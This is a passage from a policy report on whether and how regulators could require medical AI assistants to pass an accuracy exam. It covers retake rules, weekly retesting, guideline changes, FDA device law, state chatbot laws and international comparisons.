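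The USMLE program has allowed candidates four attempts at each Step since 2021, down from six. They may take no more than three in twelve months and must then wait at least six months before the fourth. A delay makes sense for people because they need time to study, but a software maker can retrain or rewrite its product in a week. For software, a waiting period would mostly keep companies from using the exam as a free testing service. Any limit should also apply to near-copies of a product, or a company could rename it and start again.

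It would be fairer to add up an unchanged product's answers from every sitting. The product with 88% accuracy could still pass the first time, but if it failed, its mistakes would count against it in later attempts. Its chance of passing within three attempts would fall from nearly 60% to about one in three. If the maker has really improved the product, the old answers no longer describe it, and the examiner should count only the new ones. To stop makers from claiming that a trivial edit is an improvement, the examiner could require them to show which mistakes they fixed. The stricter rule of 134 correct answers out of 142 works better still, since it keeps the 88% product's chance of passing below 3% even with three independent attempts.

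### How doctors are tested again

According to Lenz, the FDA's paper also draws on the periodic re-evaluation of clinicians. In the United States, this mostly happens outside licensing. States generally renew a doctor's licence based on continuing education, without another exam. Specialty boards do retest doctors, and many hospitals and insurers require board certification, although it is legally voluntary.

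Internists used to face a long exam every ten years. Since 2022 the American Board of Internal Medicine has offered a longitudinal assessment instead, which spreads the test over five years. Doctors get 30 questions a quarter and usually have four minutes for each. They may look things up but may not ask another person, and they see the correct answer and the reasoning immediately. The board decides after five years whether they have passed.

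This format would suit software even better than it suits doctors. A regulator could send every assistant 50 new cases a week, and each would answer them in minutes. If a product's accuracy fell from 92% to 86%, the first week's score might look like bad luck, because the margin of error on 50 cases is about 7.5 points. After four weeks the margin would be under 4 points, smaller than the fall. A month is much faster than an annual exam, but it is still a long time for a product with a million users. The weekly cases would catch slow decline and leave sudden changes to the maker's nightly runs.

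The board can wait five years before failing anyone because doctors learn from the feedback. A model doesn't learn from its exam answers unless its maker changes something, so a regulator should act much sooner on a bad result.

### When a guideline changes overnight

On 13 April 2021, US health authorities recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. They lifted the pause ten days later. An assistant that recommended the vaccine throughout April would have been wrong only during the pause, and an annual exam would probably have missed both changes in the guidance.

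A regulator couldn't suspend every assistant each time a guideline changed. Three or four American monographs in BMJ Best Practice changed in substance each week, so at that rate a general health assistant would never be on sale.

Suspending the affected topic makes more sense. If a health authority warns that the old advice could seriously harm people, the maker could have a day to update the product or make it refer questions on that topic to a human. An ordinary revision, such as the lower risk threshold for blood pressure tablets, could have a deadline of perhaps three months. Doctors have no such deadline and often take longer to adopt a change, but a maker can update every copy of its product at once. The guideline body knows best how urgent a change is, so it could set the deadline when it publishes the change.

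The regulator would be right to suspend the whole product when the fault isn't confined to one topic. This would apply if an assistant fell below its minimum on emergencies, or if its supplier replaced the model before the maker could show that the new version passes. For products whose answers a clinician checks, the regulator could allow a few days for the repeat test, because the clinician could catch mistakes.

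The examiner has to update its answer key just as quickly, or it will repeat AusClinBench's mistake with the rheumatic fever question.

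## Which products could be made to take the exam, and by whom

If the exam became part of FDA device review, only products that are legally medical devices would have to take it. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage from its August paper quoted by Innolitics. An insulin app with 5,000 users would have to pass the exam, but a general chatbot that millions of people ask about chest pain would not, unless it was also legally a device. A mediocre exam that covered the chatbot might well prevent more harm than an excellent one that didn't.

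### What makes software a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer that intent from the maker's claims, the product's design and the way the maker sells it. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, and two of these exclusions matter for health assistants.

The general wellness exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease, such as a sleep tracker. The clinical decision support exclusion covers software that meets four conditions, set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

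1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes or supports recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA also uses enforcement discretion, meaning it does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products even if they are devices. This is nearly as good for a maker as an exclusion, but the difference matters for an exam because the FDA can change its own enforcement policy, while only Congress can change the definition of a device.

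The agency revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026. It will no longer enforce device rules against decision support that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, giving a single recommendation usually made the software a device, according to Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026). The change exempts answers to many of the questions that a guideline exam tests best, because those questions have a single right answer.

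The table applies these rules to three products.

| Product | Does it have a medical purpose? | Wellness exclusion | Decision support exclusion | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot asked about symptoms | Disputed | No, once it discusses a disease | No, the user is a patient | The FDA leaves it alone |
| Reference tool for doctors | Yes | No | Yes, for most decisions that aren't urgent | Mostly outside device law |
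| App that tells patients to change an insulin dose | Yes | No | No | A device |

### A general chatbot asked about symptoms

If someone types "tight chest, is it stress?" and the chatbot replies that the pain could come from the heart and they should call an ambulance, neither exclusion covers that reply. The FDA's guidance says that software functions that give recommendations to patients meet the definition of a device. The chatbot therefore stays outside device law only if its maker doesn't intend a medical use.

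OpenAI says its health feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this disclaimer doesn't settle the product's intended use, because the FDA can also consider how customers use it. In their view, releasing a health chatbot without safeguards against self-diagnosis is a design choice that reveals the maker's intention.

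The argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT Health, which reads users' medical records, and weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT Health formalised what many people were already doing, including asking about symptoms, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). OpenAI's April policy paper, *Keeping Patients First* (2026), also weakens the company's own disclaimer by listing "exploring symptoms and treatment options" among the things patients can use AI for.

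In 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness wearable, about a blood pressure feature, despite the company's disclaimers. Innolitics reports that the agency cited a gauge with coloured target zones and "medical-grade" marketing, and said the disclaimers didn't outweigh them.

But the FDA seems unwilling to do the same to chatbots. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said in January that the agency did not plan to regulate platforms that simply provide information, even if some of it is inaccurate, according to *FDA: Nonmedical wearable health data won't face oversight* in Becker's Hospital Review. US courts seldom order an agency to enforce a law, so even if Martin and Peile are right, nothing might change.

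The wellness rules may also discourage good advice. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a wellness product may tell a user that seeing a professional could be helpful, but may not name a disease or recommend a specific clinical action. If a start-up followed this literally, its chatbot would tell a man with crushing chest pain only that an evaluation might help. The FDA is unlikely to punish a company whose chatbot tells him to call an ambulance, but a cautious lawyer might still object to that advice.

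### A reference tool for doctors

A doctor might ask a tool like OpenEvidence which treatments the current guideline recommends for a patient with high blood pressure. This function would usually be exempt, because the FDA lists matching a patient's details to treatment guidelines as an example of software that isn't a device. If the doctor instead enters ECG findings and blood results and asks whether the patient is having a heart attack, the same tool performs a device function, because the doctor has too little time to check its reasoning.

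The FDA makes a similar distinction for risk calculators. It would leave alone a calculator that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate one that uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours.

A tool that answers any question can fall under device law for one query and outside it for the next. An exam limited to its device functions would at least cover urgent decisions, unless the maker blocked those questions to stay exempt.

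For everything else, the law relies on the doctor to check. For example, OpenEvidence recommended a statin for a 37-year-old under a rule that starts at age 40. It cited the guideline, so a doctor who opened it could have caught the mistake, but it is unclear how often busy doctors open the guidelines cited.

### An app that changes an insulin dose

The insulin app is the easiest case. The FDA gives the example of software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime dose from carbohydrates, blood sugar and planned exercise. It fails the third condition because the user is a patient, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. The wellness policy also excludes products whose output people use to decide on medication doses. The FDA could probably examine such an app without a new definition of a device, and the maker couldn't avoid the exam with a disclaimer, because the product's whole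 purpose is to change the dose.

A small change in what the software does can change how it is regulated. Since 2024, users of Dexcom's over-the-counter glucose sensors have received wellness recommendations from a generative AI feature, which the company said did not need FDA review before release, MedTech Dive reports. The same model could use the same glucose data to write "try a smaller breakfast," which may be wellness advice, or "take two more units of insulin," which is a dosing instruction.

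### What the FDA would need from Congress

The FDA's August paper leaves open which assistants are devices and whether the agency needs new legal powers. According to Covington, it acknowledges that some or all generative AI functions used in healthcare "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight". Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Software that diagnoses and prescribes is arguably both a product, which the FDA regulates, and the practice of medicine, which the states regulate.

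Industry wants a clear limit on which products the FDA regulates as devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the legal definition, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could discourage investment. OpenAI wants the FDA to explain when AI systems are not subject to device rules. For higher-risk systems, it accepts that makers should demonstrate safety with data, "representative clinical scenarios" and monitoring, which is similar to an exam, but it opposes exhaustive submissions for each condition.

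The AMA wants Congress to make the FDA clarify which health AI products are wellness products and which are devices, so that a company can't escape regulation just by denying that its product has a medical purpose. This would help with products like ChatGPT Health but might not be enough for general chatbots. The surest way to include them would be for Congress to define coverage by what the software does. For example, the law could cover any service that gives people personal advice on whether to seek care, if more than a million people use it. A regulator could check whether a service gives such advice by sending it a few hundred messages about symptoms. Such a law would probably face a challenge on free speech grounds, because a chatbot's general health information resembles the information in a book or on a website, which doesn't need a license.

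### What states can require

States decide who may practise medicine, and both Utah's prescription pilot and the Cicero Institute's model bill rely on that power. In 2026, state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on health AI, and 33 became law in 22 states, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. Seven states set requirements for consumer chatbots.

Mental health has had the most attention. The examples below come from four summaries: DLA Piper (2025), Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* from Becker's Behavioral Health (2026).

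| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots may operate if they disclose that they are AI, with limits on sharing users' information |
| California | Companion chatbots need a protocol for suicidal content, and AI may not imply that its output comes from a licensed professional |
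| Colorado | The law bans therapy chatbots and restricts therapists' own use of AI |
| Tennessee and Idaho | Chatbots may not present themselves as qualified mental health professionals |

None of these rules sets a minimum score. They ban a service, restrict what it may claim, or require a disclosure or safety procedure. A therapy chatbot's performance therefore doesn't affect whether it is allowed in Nevada, which bans such products, or in Utah, which permits those that follow its rules.

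Lopopolo (2026) points out in *U.S. states are all over the map* that the same therapy chatbot can be legal in one state and expose its maker to criminal charges in another. In California, professional licensing boards can investigate violations directly, according to *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare* by Yoo, Razmazma and colleagues. The boards might therefore be able to enforce an exam, though legislators would first have to create one.

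Under federal law, a state's safety requirements for a medical device can't differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied this rule most strictly to devices with premarket approval. A state exam would therefore be easier to defend in court for products that aren't devices, which are the ones the FDA can't regulate.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers onerous. The order can't repeal a state law, but a small state may not want to risk a lawsuit. OpenAI also opposes state-by-state authorisation of products. Fifty exams with fifty pass marks would be wasteful, but a few states could share one exam, as they already share the USMLE.

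### The UK, the EU, Australia and China

As of early December 2026, no regulator in these four places is known to require a minimum score on medical advice before an assistant goes on sale. Their rules differ more on which products they cover than on testing.

| Place | Which assistants count as devices | Is a numerical score required before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Those that developers make or adapt for a medical purpose | No |
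| EU | Those whose makers state a medical purpose | No |
| Australia | Those whose makers intend a medical purpose, with some decision support exempt from registration | No |
| China | Mainly software that analyses data from medical devices | Not for medical accuracy |

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. In 2024 the agency launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which selected companies and regulators work out how to test difficult AI products. One of the first products was a tool that answers clinicians' questions from NICE guidelines. Completing the programme doesn't give a company permission to sell its product, so it is closer to designing an exam than to taking one. In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission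 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

Whether EU device law covers a product depends heavily on the purpose its maker states in its labels, instructions and advertising. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an independent body before sale. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their instructions to state that accuracy, but it sets no minimum figure.

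Those duties were originally due to apply to devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay of up to a year, and a month later it proposed to stop most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to devices. Neither proposal contained a pass mark for health advice. The EU could set one through common specifications, a legal tool it has used to set minimum performance figures for HIV tests.

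Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration exempts some decision support software for health professionals from registration, on conditions similar to the American ones. The exempt software is still a device, so Australia could extend an exam such as Epstein's proposed minimum standard to these products without first redefining them. Their suppliers also have to notify the regulator, so it would know who they are.

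China's 2021 guidance on classifying medical AI focuses on software that processes data from medical devices, such as scans. Software that works from a patient's own account of their symptoms generally falls outside device law, so a Chinese chatbot for chest pain could avoid device review even if its maker called it medical. Separate rules on online care forbid AI to take a doctor's place or generate prescriptions automatically.

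China also has the closest thing to a numerical entrance test for general chatbots. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 calls for at least 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers to be acceptable. The chatbot should also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The test mostly covers prohibited content and would be a poor model for judging medical advice. But it shows that a government can set numerical standards for general chatbots without deciding whether they are medical devices.

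### Would makers avoid the exam?

An exam that covers only medical devices gives makers a reason to deny that their product is a medical device. The best evidence that they already do this comes from people in the industry, such as the lawyer who told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools stay just outside FDA regulation. There seems to be no study of how many makers have changed their claims or removed features to keep their products from being treated as devices.

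The Whoop case shows how much a maker's wording can matter. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) presents Whoop's recovery after the January guidance as a benefit of deregulation, while Innolitics says the FDA is still strict about what Whoop had done. Both could be right. A maker may now show estimated blood pressure for wellness purposes but still can't call the reading medical-grade, though the sensor might be equally accurate under either description.

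*Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from Free the People, a group that campaigns against regulation, claims that device rules push companies to cripple their health tools to fit the wellness exception. Some companies plausibly do this, and an exam could make the problem worse. A company that improved its chatbot's advice on chest pain would risk having to put it through the exam, which it could avoid by leaving the advice vague. Much of this incentive would disappear if the requirement depended on what a product does, since a disclaimer wouldn't exempt it.

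### Would users and small companies lose out?

Requiring a wide range of products to take the exam has risks, because if a tested assistant refuses to discuss a topic, its user can open another chatbot or run a downloaded model that no regulator can inspect. People already use general chatbots for purposes their makers may not advertise. A researcher told an FDA committee meeting that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, MedTech Dive reported. State bans on therapy chatbots may therefore push some people towards general ones, but nobody seems to have measured this.

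People who stopped using chatbots wouldn't necessarily be worse off. In the British study described earlier, people without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, though the result might be different with today's better chatbots.

The cost of an exam would be harder for small companies to bear. Nobody knows what such an exam would cost, but if it and the study that follows it cost $2 million, that would be 20 cents per user for a product with 10 million users and $400 per user for one with 5,000.

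In a 2017 study of ordinary medical devices, the economist Ariel Stern found that the first high-risk device of a new type spent 34% longer in FDA review than later ones, and that small companies were less likely to be first. She also found that reviews were meaningfully shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for the device type. A published exam could therefore help small companies by making clear what they have to prove, as long as the fee was modest. Scaling the fee to revenue would help too, and the FDA already charges small businesses less for device reviews.

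### Whose guidelines would other countries get?

Regulators in many smaller countries can't afford to review every product themselves, so they rely on decisions by the FDA or European authorities, a practice the World Health Organization encourages. If they relied on an American exam the same way, they would also accept American guidelines as the answer key.

An assistant that passes an exam based on American guidelines could still be unsafe in Uganda. In much of rural Uganda, a child with a fever needs a malaria test, which such an exam would probably not cover. "Call an ambulance" is the right answer for chest pain in Chicago but useless where there are no ambulances.

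No country requires such an exam yet, so there is no evidence of harm from importing one. There is some evidence that models already favour richer countries' guidance. In the studies described earlier, Gemini models did better against American answer keys than International ones, and some models on AusClinBench gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. Both comparisons involve a rich country's guidelines, so the gap could be larger for a country whose guidelines are harder to find online.

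A smaller country could accept the parts of the foreign result that should depend less on local medicine, such as whether an assistant gives the same answer to a reworded question or resists pressure from a user. Its own doctors could then write perhaps 200 cases about local diseases, available drugs and how to reach a hospital. That is about the size of AusClinBench, which one general practitioner wrote.
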